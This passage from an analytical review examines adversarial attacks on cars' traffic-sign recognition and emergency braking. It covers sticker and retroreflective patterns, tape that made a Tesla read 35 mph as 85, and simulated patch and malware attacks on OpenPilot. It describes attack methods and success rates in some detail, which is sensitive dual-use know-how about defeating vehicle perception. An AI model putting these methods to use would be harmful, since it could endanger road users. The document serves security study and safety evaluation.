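P(appearing works) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With five segments, the same per-segment rate leads to very different results:

| Success in each segment (x) | Hiding attack (x⁵) | Appearing attack (1 − (1 − x)⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 17% | 99.8% |
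| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

If an attack's success rate in each of m segments is x, its rate over the whole approach to a car with sign memory is xᵐ for hiding a sign, which is at most x, and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ for making a false one appear, which is at least x. Hiding a sign is therefore never easier than making one appear when the per-segment rates are equal. With five segments, an attacker needs a success rate of 87% in each to hide a sign in half of all approaches, but only 13% to make a false sign appear equally often.

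When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks in this way, many of the published numbers fell sharply. The success rate of white-box attacks dropped from 56.8% to 6.6%, close to the 5.9% that five equal segments would give. Hiding attacks transferred to another model scored about 13%. One design improvement that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added about one. One team's hiding attack had looked stronger than its appearing attack under the usual score, but was weaker under the new one.

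These figures are calculated from detection rates on research models. The formula also treats segments as independent, but they are correlated, as neighbouring frames are. If all segments succeeded or failed together, a hiding attack would work with probability x instead of xᵐ. The true probability is probably between the two, so the recalculated 6.6% is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. For appearing attacks, the same correlation makes the formula overestimate the attacker's chance of success.

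The formula also implies that driving slowly in the road test favoured the car. Because m is inversely proportional to speed, a car at 5 mph gets seven times as many opportunities to store a sign as a car at 35 mph. If an approach has seven segments at 5 mph and one at 35 mph, a pattern that succeeds in 90% of segments would hide the sign in 48% of slow approaches and 90% of fast ones. The researchers had good safety reasons for driving slowly, but some of the 28 zeros might be higher at normal speed.

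### How much of the resistance comes from memory?

Sign memory protects a car less than the formulas suggest, because it cannot help if the detector never finds the sign. The one car that missed stop signs had sign memory. One clear view would have been enough for it to store the sign, so the two successful patterns must have hidden the sign for practically the whole approach, three times out of three.

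The car without sign memory is a stronger counterexample, because it resisted every attack with no stored sign to rely on. It must have read the altered signs well enough, and late enough in the approach, to display them. Wang and colleagues suggest only that memory might be one major factor.

The most likely other cause is that the patterns transferred badly. A pattern designed on YOLO v5 depends on the features that YOLO v5 uses, and a car maker's model may have learned different features from different images taken by a different camera. Results from four cars can't show how much was due to bad transfer and how much to memory. The dashboard icon looks the same whether the car's detector missed an altered sign for most of the approach or never missed it at all. Telling these cases apart would require frame-by-frame detections from the cars' own cameras.

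If a car resists hiding attacks because it remembers signs it has already detected, it should resist any such attack that sometimes lets the sign be detected, but if it resists because attack patterns transfer poorly to it, the protection lasts only until somebody finds a pattern that transfers.

### Production cars that did misread signs

Several teams have found such patterns. The earliest test was *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Harman, a supplier of car electronics. They designed patterns to make a car read one speed limit as another. They knew nothing about the car's sign-recognition model and expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to fool it, so they first screened about 1,500 altered signs. They displayed the signs on a television, photographed the screen from various angles, and ran a second classifier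 on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled that classifier from more than 90% of the angles at which it could read the original. They printed some of these at full size and drove a production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h, recording its sign readings from its internal data network.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The printed signs had all passed the screening, so a typical pattern would do much worse. But an attacker can screen patterns as Harman did, and needs only one that works.

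Morgulis and colleagues also scored their test differently from the one on four cars. They counted an attack as successful if the car read the wrong limit or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, which happened with some signs. They counted it as a failure if the car did not react to the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues would have counted that as a success. Scored as a hiding attack, the Harman signs would have had a success rate of at least 40%. Sign memory may also protect less against a misread sign than against a hidden one, because the car can store the wrong limit as easily as the right one.

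Jia and colleagues tested their attack on a new car that could recognise only speed limits. The car's display showed 40 when it passed an ordinary 40 sign, but not when it passed either of two altered versions. The paper does not name the car, and it gives photographs of the display instead of a success rate over repeated runs.

The University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* (2022), a news item about the paper, overstated this result. In its account, the researchers used a 2021 car to run experiments in sun, cloud and darkness, at distances up to 30 metres and angles up to 60 degrees. In the paper, those conditions, and the success rates above 90% from a moving vehicle, come from tests of a YOLO v5 detector. The evidence from the production car is an icon that failed to appear. The news item warned of "life-threatening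 situations", and the paper's conclusion also calls the result life-threatening, but no car in the experiment steered or braked by itself. The same type of attack later failed on four other cars, which makes a general danger even less likely.

A newer attack has done better against hidden obstacles such as memory. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) used patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source, as many road signs do. The patches match the sign's colour by day, but in dim light the car's headlights make them shine into its camera. The researchers tested them on a Japanese 30 km/h sign with a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note, driving each car towards the sign 20 times from 50 metres away.

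The Yaris recognised the ordinary sign in 95% of runs and the altered one in 40%. For the e-Note, the rates were 90% and 25%. The paper reports attack success rates of 60% and 75%, which include the few runs in which the cars would have missed the sign anyway. Altering the sign lowered recognition by 55 percentage points for the Yaris and 65 for the e-Note, far too much to be chance in 20 runs. In the examples shown, the Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50, and the e-Note displayed 60.

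Both cars were moving at only 5 km/h, so they had 36 seconds to read the sign. Success in that time suggests that the pattern rarely failed during the approach. If a car had seven opportunities to store the sign between 50 and 15 metres, one for every 5 metres, the attack would need a success rate of about 93% at each to succeed 60% of the time overall. That is plausible, because in separate tests with research models, patches on a US 65 mph sign worked in at least 95% of frames at every distance from 15 to 50 metres. The researchers think that short-term memory explains why the production cars resisted better than the research models, but they did not test either car for it.

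Distance may also explain why earlier attacks had failed on speed limit signs. A car must read a stop sign early enough to brake, but a speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and these cars display it only after passing the sign. The detector can therefore use the whole approach, including the last few metres, where the sign looks largest. A pattern has to keep working there too, which is difficult even for retroreflective patches. In stationary tests against a research classifier, patches on stop signs lost some of their effect at close range because less light from the headlights reached them at steep angles.

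In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, researchers drove two production cars past posters that most people did not take for road signs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each arrangement. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away from the site so that it would forget the sign. At night, a stop-sign version of the poster fooled a research detector in only 48% of frames. If each of five independent segments had a 48% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 96%. This is a prediction, because the researchers did not test that version on the production cars at night.

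A paper can name a car without reporting a test of that car's software. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes a Tesla Model Y as the victim's vehicle in its road test, but the Tesla carried a dashcam that sent video to a separate computer running public models. The attack hid the sign from one of those models in 92% of frames in dim light and 31% in brighter light, and neither figure applies to Tesla's software. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests a spinning infrared display placed in front of a sign, also against research classifiers, at distances up to 20 metres.

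### From the display to the accelerator

All of these tests measured how the car read the sign. What the car does with that reading depends on the functions that use it. In the simplest case, it shows an icon, and a sign hidden from the car's system means only that the icon is missing or out of date. The driver can still see the real sign through the windscreen. An incorrect icon does harm if the driver relies on it, as someone might on an unfamiliar road at night. A driver who travels at 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone because of a wrong icon needs about 30 metres to stop, compared with 14 metres at 30 km/h, assuming one second to react and hard braking at 6 m/s². The error also lasts longer than a missed stop sign, because a speed limit stays in force until the next one.

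Some cars also compare the limit with their current speed and warn the driver if they are speeding. A reading that is too high suppresses a warning the driver should get, and one that is too low produces a false warning. The error is more serious if the car passes the reading to its cruise control, because the car can then change speed without the driver touching a pedal.

In 2020, the security firm McAfee used altered signs to fool two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, both with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. Its researchers started with stop signs but switched to speed limits after concluding that cars at the time did not brake in response to stop signs. Four stickers, designed using the researchers' own classifier, made the system read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then removed the stickers one at a time, and the attack kept working. Even a single strip of black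 tape about two inches long, extending the middle bar of the 3, produced a reading of 85.

The tape is hardly an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense. It makes the 3 look somewhat more like an 8, which a person could think of without an optimiser. It supports Gilmer and colleagues' argument that a real attacker would use whatever is simplest. But McAfee found that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, so the simple method was also discreet.

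With the tape in place, the car's cruise control began to accelerate towards 85 mph. This happened only with the first version of a function that set the cruise speed from the sign reading, and only after the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) has a misleading title, because the set speed rose by 50 mph but the driver braked well before the car reached it. At a moderate 2 m/s², going from 35 to 85 mph would take 11 seconds and about 300 metres, so an attentive driver would have time to notice. Beene (2020) reported in *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* that nobody was hurt and that McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. In its own account, McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time".

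According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016. When McAfee briefly tested a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera, the tape did not fool it. But cars stay on the road for many years, and neither company had announced plans to fix the older system.

McAfee's is the only one of these production-car tests in which the altered sign changed how fast the car drove:

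| Test | Production cars | Altered sign | Result | What the testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | One model, unnamed | Speed limits | About 40% of selected signs worked | Readings on the car's data network |
| McAfee | Two 2016 Teslas | 35 mph | Read as 85 mph | Display and cruise control speed |
| Jia and colleagues | One 2021 model, unnamed | 40 km/h | Display did not show 40 | Display |
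| Wang and colleagues | Four models from 2023 or 2024 | Stop, 25 mph | 2 of 30 combinations worked | Display |
| *Trapped by Their Own Light* | 2024 Toyota Yaris, 2024 Nissan e-Note | 30 km/h | Missed in 60% and 75% of runs | Display |
| *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* | Two models, unnamed | False 5 km/h and children-crossing signs | Displayed in 97% of runs | Display |

*Trapped by Their Own Light* argues that a wrong reading immediately affects a car's speed control, so a test of the display is direct evidence of real-world impact. That is roughly right for a car built like the 2016 Teslas but wrong for one that only shows an icon, and the experiment did not establish which kind the Yaris and the e-Note were. The same uncertainty applies to the two successful combinations in the test on four cars. A missing stop-sign icon would matter a great deal if the car used the same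 reading to brake, but very little otherwise.

### Checking the camera against a map

A car that knows its position can look up the speed limit on a digital map, or check whether there should be a stop sign at the next junction. Stickers on signs can't alter the map, but few cars seem to use maps for sign recognition. *Trapped by Their Own Light* cites a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 12 of 13 major car makers relied on the camera alone.

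The paper argues that maps are a weak defence because detailed ones are expensive to maintain and cover limited areas, updates arrive late, and temporary signs may never appear on them. Limited coverage matters less for robotaxis, many of which operate only in areas their operator has mapped. The problem applies mainly to privately owned cars, which can go anywhere and have a driver to catch the error.

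A car with a map still needs a rule for when the map and the camera disagree. If it always used the map's limit, it would miss a new 30 km/h limit outside a school until the next update, and if it always used the camera's, it would gain nothing from the map. Taking the lower of the two limits would have kept McAfee's Tesla at 35 mph and would defeat the retroreflective patches wherever the map had the correct limit, but it would also make the car obey a false 5 km/h sign. Ignoring implausible changes, such as a drop to 5 km/h on a motorway, would filter out the most extreme false signs but not moderate ones, such as 60 in place of 80.

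Roadworks are the hardest case for any such rule. The temporary limit is usually lower than the one on the map, workers may be close to the traffic, and the camera is often the only source with the right number. The car therefore has to rely on the camera, and the map can't correct the error if a pattern hides or alters the temporary sign.

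## What does automatic emergency braking do, and can it make up for a misread sign?

When neither a map nor the driver corrects a misread sign, automatic emergency braking (AEB) may still prevent a crash, because it reacts to obstacles, not signs. It does nothing if the car runs a stop sign into an empty junction, but it may stop the car in time if a pedestrian is crossing, depending on its sensors, how the car combines their data and the kinds of collision its maker designed it for.

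### From an obstacle to the brakes

*Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, by Berdich and Groza, describes a typical automatic emergency braking (AEB) sequence. The front camera and a long-range radar detect an obstacle, and the car warns the driver with a sound and a light. It then brakes in three stages, two partial and one full. AEB can also add force when a driver brakes too gently. The US road safety regulator's rule on AEB, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), covers systems that do this.

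The decision to brake usually depends on the time to collision (TTC), which is the distance to the obstacle, r, divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, w:

TTC = r / w.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds when it is 28 metres behind a stationary car. If the car in front is moving at 30 km/h, the gap closes at 20 km/h and the TTC is 5 seconds.

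As with stop signs, a car that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of w²/2a to bring the closing speed to zero. Dividing by w gives the latest moment at which braking can still prevent contact:

latest TTC = w / 2a.

At 6 m/s², a vehicle can avoid a collision if it starts braking at least 1.2 seconds before it would hit the obstacle at a closing speed of 50 km/h, or 1.9 seconds at 80 km/h, not counting the time the brakes take to respond. Waiting until close to that limit reduces unnecessary braking, because many apparent emergencies end harmlessly when the driver brakes late or the pedestrian stops at the kerb. But at 80 km/h the vehicle must start braking at least 41 metres from the obstacle, so the system needs reliable detections at that distance.

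### What radar measures and what the camera adds

A radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. An echo from distance r arrives after 2r/c, where c is the speed of light, so the echo from an obstacle 30 metres away arrives after 0.2 microseconds. The radar gets the closing speed w from the Doppler effect, which raises the frequency of an echo from an approaching object by 2w/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Car radars commonly work at about 77 GHz, with a wavelength of 3.9 mm, so a closing speed of 20 m/s raises the frequency by about 10 kHz. Radar therefore directly measures both quantities in the TTC formula, distance and closing speed, by day or night. Automotive Dive gives its range as more than 1,000 feet (about 300 metres).

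Radar is much worse at detecting outlines. In one of NHTSA's tests, a car must drive at 80 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart without braking hard. Two seconds before it reaches them, the car is 44 metres away and the gap spans less than 6 degrees. A radar that can't separate echoes so close together would register the two parked cars as one obstacle across the lane.

Radar also has trouble telling stationary objects apart. The Doppler shift makes it easy to pick out a vehicle moving differently from its surroundings. But when a car is driving at 80 km/h, everything stationary straight ahead has the same closing speed, whether it is a broken-down car, a drain cover or a sign gantry above the road. Discarding stationary echoes would also discard those from broken-down cars, so a system that keeps stationary echoes needs another way to tell which ones matter.

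A camera can provide that. It shows the outline of an object, its position in the lane and usually what it is. A camera can also estimate TTC without knowing the distance, from how fast the object's width in the image, s, grows. At a constant closing speed,

TTC = s / (rate at which s grows).

If a car is 100 pixels wide in the image and its width is growing by 50 pixels per second, the TTC is 2 seconds. So a camera can run AEB without radar. NHTSA estimated that about 5% of new vehicles would need a radar as a second sensor to meet its rule, and presumably these rely on cameras. The TTC calculation only works if the detector has found the object and drawn a reasonable box around it, so an attack that hides the object also removes the width the calculation needs.

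### Either sensor, or both?

Suppose the camera misses 5% of real hazards and the radar misses 10%, and their errors are independent. If either sensor may trigger the brakes, the car misses a hazard only when both sensors miss it:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

If both sensors must agree, the car misses a hazard unless both detect it:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%.

If an attack hides every hazard from the camera, the either-sensor rule depends on the radar alone and misses 10% of hazards, twenty times its normal miss rate. The both-agree rule misses every hazard.

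The reason to require agreement, despite these numbers, is that it reduces false alarms. Suppose that for each harmless object the car passes, the camera has a 0.1% chance of reporting a hazard and the radar a 0.2% chance. The either-sensor rule then brakes for about 0.3% of harmless objects and the both-agree rule for 0.0002%. If a car passes 100,000 harmless objects for every real emergency, the either-sensor rule brakes needlessly 300 times per emergency, which few drivers would tolerate, while the both-agree rule does so once every five emergencies.

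| | Either sensor | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards missed, no attack | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Real hazards missed when an attack hides them from the camera | 10% | 100% |
| Harmless objects that cause braking, no attack | 0.3% | 0.0002% |
| Harmless scenes that cause braking when an attack makes the camera report a hazard | 100% | 0.2% |

The last row shows that requiring both sensors to agree also has a security benefit. An attacker who can make the camera report a false pedestrian will stop the car every time under the either-sensor rule, but under the both-agree rule only when the radar also raises a false alarm. The either-sensor rule protects against hiding attacks, though, so a designer who expects both hiding and appearing attacks has to accept some weakness against one of them or find a better sensor.

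Real errors are not independent. For example, a pedestrian at night can be hard for a camera to detect and return a weaker radar echo than a car does. If 2% of hazards are missed by both sensors, instead of the 0.5% expected with independent errors, the either-sensor rule misses four times as many. The both-agree rule's miss rate falls slightly, to 5% + 10% − 2% = 13%, because more of the misses overlap.

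A car's wiring doesn't show which rule it uses. According to the service manual that Berdich and Groza consulted for a Hyundai Kona, the car's camera and radar exchange data over a private link, and the radar unit contains the AEB function. That arrangement could support any of these rules. A maker could also combine them, for example by letting one sensor trigger a warning or gentle braking but requiring both for a full stop.

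In Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024), carmakers warned that NHTSA's stricter requirements would make cars brake for no reason more often. This phantom braking, as the trade press calls it, can cause a crash if the driver behind is too close. The motoring organisation AAA accepted that the technology was imperfect but said carmakers would have to get comfortable with taking it further. Both positions fit the table, because requiring a system to miss fewer hazards with the same sensors and software usually means accepting more false alarms.

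### Letting radar propose and the camera confirm

In a third arrangement, the radar picks out a possible obstacle and the camera checks only that spot. The system still acts only if both sensors detect the object. But checking one spot is easier than searching the whole image, so designers can set a low threshold for the camera's confirmation and miss fewer hazards.

*Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes such a system, built on a golf cart with a commercial car radar, a camera and a motor that pulls the brake pedal by a chain. Once the radar has registered an object in three updates in a row, software marks the object's position in the camera image with a box. The box covers 4.3% of the frame when the object is 8 metres away and 1.3% at 25 metres.

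The camera check counts the pixels in the box that lie on an edge, meaning a sharp change in brightness, and uses no neural network. It confirms the obstacle if these pixels make up at least 2.5% of the box. People and vehicles usually have many more edges than empty road or sky.

Akula and colleagues staged 33 hazards at 20 to 30 km/h, including pedestrians who emerged from behind parked vehicles, and the cart braked for all of them. It also braked in all three further tests, in which they placed objects near the cart but outside its path.

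With no misses in 33 tests, the true miss rate could be as high as 8.7% at the 95% confidence level, and three tests give an even rougher estimate of the false-alarm rate. Still, a system that brakes for everything would get exactly these scores, so the perfect detection record means little unless the false alarms are considered too.

The cart brakes for a confirmed object between 3 and 25 metres away if the time to collision is below 3.5 seconds. At 30 km/h, an object 25 metres away is only 3 seconds away, so the cart can brake as soon as the object comes within range. Even gentle braking at 3 m/s² would stop it in about 12 metres. Braking this early makes misses unlikely, but it leaves no time for a situation to resolve itself. The published rule also contains no explicit test of whether the object is in the cart's path.

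For the same reason, the false alarms may have no easy fix. Akula and colleagues expect a stricter edge threshold of 8% to reduce them substantially. In a sample of 317 image regions, the stricter threshold cut false confirmations from 80 to 24 but raised missed obstacles from 1 to 29 out of 159. Also, the objects in the three false-alarm tests were real. If a camera check only detects whether something is there, it can correctly confirm an object beside the road, and the cart will still brake.

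The check also worked less well in evening images. Only 27% of the regions that passed it contained an obstacle, compared with about 77% in daylight, because street lights and reflections also produce edges. The researchers chose the sample to cover the full range of edge densities, so 27% is not the rate a driver would experience, but the drop is large.

The cart also braked during 29 of 33 ordinary drives. The researchers reviewed these and found a real obstacle ahead each time. These were not necessarily emergencies, since a driver approaching a queue at a red light also has a real obstacle ahead but intends to stop.

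Nobody tested this system against adversarial patterns, but judging by its design, a patch that hides a person from a neural network would probably pass the check, because such patches are usually full of contrasting shapes, which add edges. Plain surfaces are the weak point, so an attacker would need only something large and smooth. A corrugated metal sheet at 10.7 metres failed the check, with edges in 0.3% of its box, and so did the front of a building in near-darkness at 3.2 metres.

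### What the rules require of AEB

The US standard, FMVSS 127, sets results that a car must achieve on a test track and lets the manufacturer decide how to achieve them. Its current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, does not specify any sensor.

AEB must work for a vehicle ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h. The car only has to avoid contact altogether at lower speeds. It must stop for a stationary car from up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes moderately one second after the warning. From up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting an adult crossing the road, and from up to 50 km/h, a child who steps out from behind parked cars. Some of the pedestrian tests are in the dark.

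Two tests check for false braking at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives through a gap between parked cars, and in the other it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. Both tests are good checks on a radar, because a steel plate reflects radio waves strongly and the gap is hard to resolve. No test in the standard alters the appearance of a car or pedestrian, and neither false-braking test uses a misleading picture, so a car could pass the whole standard and still brake for a poster of a pedestrian.

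The test track is also tidier than most roads. It must have no signs, bridges or gantries overhead, and no stationary objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path except the test objects. These conditions make results repeatable, but they remove much of the clutter that makes stationary objects difficult for radar.

Under the current rule, carmakers don't have to comply until September 2029. After NHTSA amended the rule in November 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, asked a federal appeals court to review it. In April, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that this litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers uncertain about the rule. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, dated 24 November 2026, only proposes moving the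 deadline to September 2031, and the public has 60 days to comment.

NHTSA said it wants the delay because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model-year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

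UN Regulation 152, which applies in many other countries, covers collisions with a car ahead in the same lane and with pedestrians. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, amendments that took effect in September 2021 added a bicycle test and revised the assessment of false reactions. False activation is still under discussion there too, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper from September 2025 on reducing it, along with proposed changes from Britain and Japan.

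### How many crashes does AEB prevent?

AEB is already common without the US rule. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers, reports that 20 carmakers have fulfilled a 2016 pledge to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles. The pledge's standard was low, since a car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph, which would still mean a collision at 15 mph. Many current systems do much better, and IIHS now tests them at higher speeds, with a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets as well as a car.

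NHTSA's 2024 rule cites two IIHS estimates of AEB's effect on real roads. IIHS estimated in 2020 that AEB halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front, and in 2022 that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. Both estimates are based on cars older than those on sale now, so they may understate what the best current systems achieve. NHTSA expects its rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

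Even by the older figures, AEB is valuable, but if it prevents a quarter of pedestrian crashes, three-quarters still happen. Darkness is probably part of the reason. According to NHTSA, 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, and current systems struggled in its tests under those conditions.

### After a misread sign

A sticker on a stop sign changes nothing about how a pedestrian looks to the camera or the radar. If the sign is all that the attacker has altered, AEB should work as well as it normally does. How much that helps depends on what the car meets beyond the sign:

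| In the car's way | US tests (FMVSS 127) | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Car stopped in the same lane | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian crossing | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclist | No | Yes |
| Car crossing from a side road | No | No |

The US text defines a lead vehicle as one in the same lane, facing the same way. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) has a similar scope to the UN rule, covering rear-end collisions, pedestrians and bicycles. Carmakers may go further, but none of these rules requires them to.

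The omission matters because stop signs are meant largely to prevent collisions with crossing traffic, which are more often deadly than rear-end crashes. In 2019, NHTSA counted 6,087 fatal angle crashes in the US, a category that includes most collisions between crossing vehicles, and 2,363 fatal rear-end crashes, although rear-end crashes were far more common overall.

Geometry makes crossing cars difficult. Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles and will collide in T seconds if neither brakes. One is v₁T from the collision point and the other is v₂T, so the second car appears at an angle θ from straight ahead, where

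tan θ = v₂ / v₁.

T cancels out, so the angle stays the same until the crash. For a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the angle is about 6 degrees, well inside any forward camera's view. For two cars at the same speed, it is 45 degrees. A camera that covers 30 degrees to either side would not show the other car until just before impact. Buildings and parked vehicles also often block the view at such angles.

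A wider view solves only part of the problem. A car 4.5 metres long, crossing at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), is in the path of a car 1.8 metres wide for 0.47 seconds. If AEB brakes only once an object enters its path, it has less than half a second to act, which at 6 m/s² cuts the car's speed by about 6 mph. To stop from 30 mph, it has to start braking 1.1 seconds before the collision would happen, when the other car is 15 metres to the side. At that point the system can't determine whether the other driver will stop. If it braked for every car within 15 metres of a junction, it would brake needlessly at many junctions.

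The car with right of way may have AEB too, but the same geometry applies from its side. Its AEB could help most when the car that ran the sign is moving slowly or has already stopped across the road.

Misread speed limits are different, because the danger comes from the car's speed rather than from one junction. Suppose a car reads a 50 km/h limit as 60 km/h, a pedestrian steps out, and AEB begins to brake at 6 m/s² from 16 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car would stop just in time. At 60 km/h, AEB removes nearly half the speed, but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h, which is a serious collision.

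Larger errors can take a car past the speeds at which the rules require AEB to prevent a collision. If the Tesla that read 35 mph as 85 had reached its new cruising speed, it would have been doing 137 km/h. At that speed, FMVSS 127 requires AEB to react to a vehicle ahead, but not to avoid hitting it. The rule doesn't require AEB to react to pedestrians above 73 km/h.

If a false stop sign makes a car brake on an open road, the danger is that the vehicle behind will hit it. The AEB that matters is then the following vehicle's, and AEB handles rear-end collisions best. In some of the US tests, a lead car brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g while the test car follows 12 to 40 metres behind at 50 or 80 km/h. Those tests don't cover a lead car that brakes harder than 0.5 g or a vehicle following less than 12 metres behind, and an older vehicle may have no AEB at all.

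## If the camera is fooled about what is ahead, does radar prevent the crash?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can still react to other vehicles after the car misreads a sign. An attack that makes the vehicle ahead look farther away is harder to recover from, because AEB may rely on the same camera. Radar measures distance directly, and a printed pattern doesn't affect its echoes. Whether radar prevents the crash depends on whether the car can brake based on the radar measurement without confirmation from the camera.

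### A false distance, with and without AEB

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on OpenPilot, whose speed controller Wang and colleagues had used in their stop-sign tests. The car drove at 50 mph towards slower traffic in six scenarios. In one, the car ahead braked to a stop, and in another, a car cut in from the next lane.

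The researchers simulated the effect of an adversarial patch on the back of the car ahead by altering OpenPilot's distance estimate directly, without showing it a patch. They added 10 metres once the car was within 80 metres, 15 metres within 25, and 38 metres within 20, so a car 20 metres away seemed to be 58 metres away. If the gap was closing at 20 mph (8.9 m/s), the true time to collision was 2.2 seconds, but OpenPilot's estimate was 6.5 seconds.

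The experiments also included a false steering signal, such as a patch on the road might cause, and both errors together. Each type of error got 120 runs, and every run without safeguards ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented. The command check blocks acceleration and braking commands outside set limits.

| Safeguards | False distance | False steering | Both |
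|---|---|---|---|
| AEB using the same false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command check, AEB using false data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, command check, AEB with an independent sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

When the distance was false, automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented all accidents if its input was independent of the fooled camera, and a fifth of them if it wasn't. Independent input made almost no difference when the steering was false, because AEB can't steer. AEB still prevented some of those accidents by stopping the car before it left its lane.

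The 100% is a best case, because the independent sensor always reported the true distance, which no real radar does, and the simulated AEB braked very early. At 50 mph, the AEB applied 90% of full braking once the time to collision fell below 5.9 seconds. Behind a car doing 30 mph, that happens at 53 metres, although braking at 6 m/s² from 7 metres would avoid contact. An AEB system with this setting would probably brake needlessly in ordinary traffic, and Chen and colleagues did not report how often theirs did.

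The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Chen and colleagues assumed that the patch works throughout the approach, and they took the size of the errors from an earlier study in which malware altered the camera's images. On recorded drives, that malware shifted the estimated distance of cars within 20 metres by an average of 19 metres, half the 38 metres that Chen and colleagues added. The attack did not cause every accident, since OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without it, ten of them when the car ahead braked to a stop.

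The finding that the driver prevented 40% of accidents depends on a crude model, in which the driver braked 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible problem. One such problem was a gap shorter than a car's length, which a car closing at 20 mph covers in about half a second. Even a driver who reacted in one second prevented only 53% of accidents. An attentive driver would probably notice the shrinking gap sooner, and a distracted one might not notice it at all. The 40% may also be a misprint, because the same row of the results lists accidents in only 52% of runs.

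### Did AEB get in the driver's way?

When both distance and steering were false, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but a driver with AEB and the command check prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to AEB, which had priority in the simulation and could override the driver.

Their results don't support this. With the driver and the command check but no AEB, the figure was 38%. Adding AEB raised it to 50% when AEB used false data and 52% when it used an independent sensor. The drop therefore came with the command check, and they did not test the driver and AEB without that check. The driver's 69% was probably not due to chance, since drivers who reacted in 1 to 2 seconds prevented 68% to 71%.

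It is unclear why the command check would do harm. It limits braking to 3.5 m/s², which could weaken an emergency stop, but it had the lowest priority of the safeguards and caused no such drop when only the distance was false. AEB may still conflict with a driver trying to steer around an obstacle, but this experiment doesn't show that it did.

### Altering the pixels from inside the car

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies malware that targets adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down behind other traffic. The attacker gains remote access to the car once and installs software that alters camera images before OpenPilot's neural network processes them. The software changes only the pixels that show the car ahead, by at most 1.5% of their full range. That is slightly below the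 4/255 (about 1.6%) limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so this is a pixel-level perturbation in the strict sense.

The simulated car drove at 60 mph towards a slower car 75 metres ahead. Without safeguards, the attack caused a crash in all 1,000 runs. It needed both an optimised pattern and good timing. Random noise at the right moments caused crashes in 0.7% of runs, and the optimised pattern at random moments caused them in 3.5%.

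Zhou and colleagues then added a driver, a command check and three versions of AEB:

| AEB | Runs that ended in a crash |
|---|---|
| Off | 100% |
| On, using the altered images | 89.6% |
| On, using an independent camera | 48.7% |

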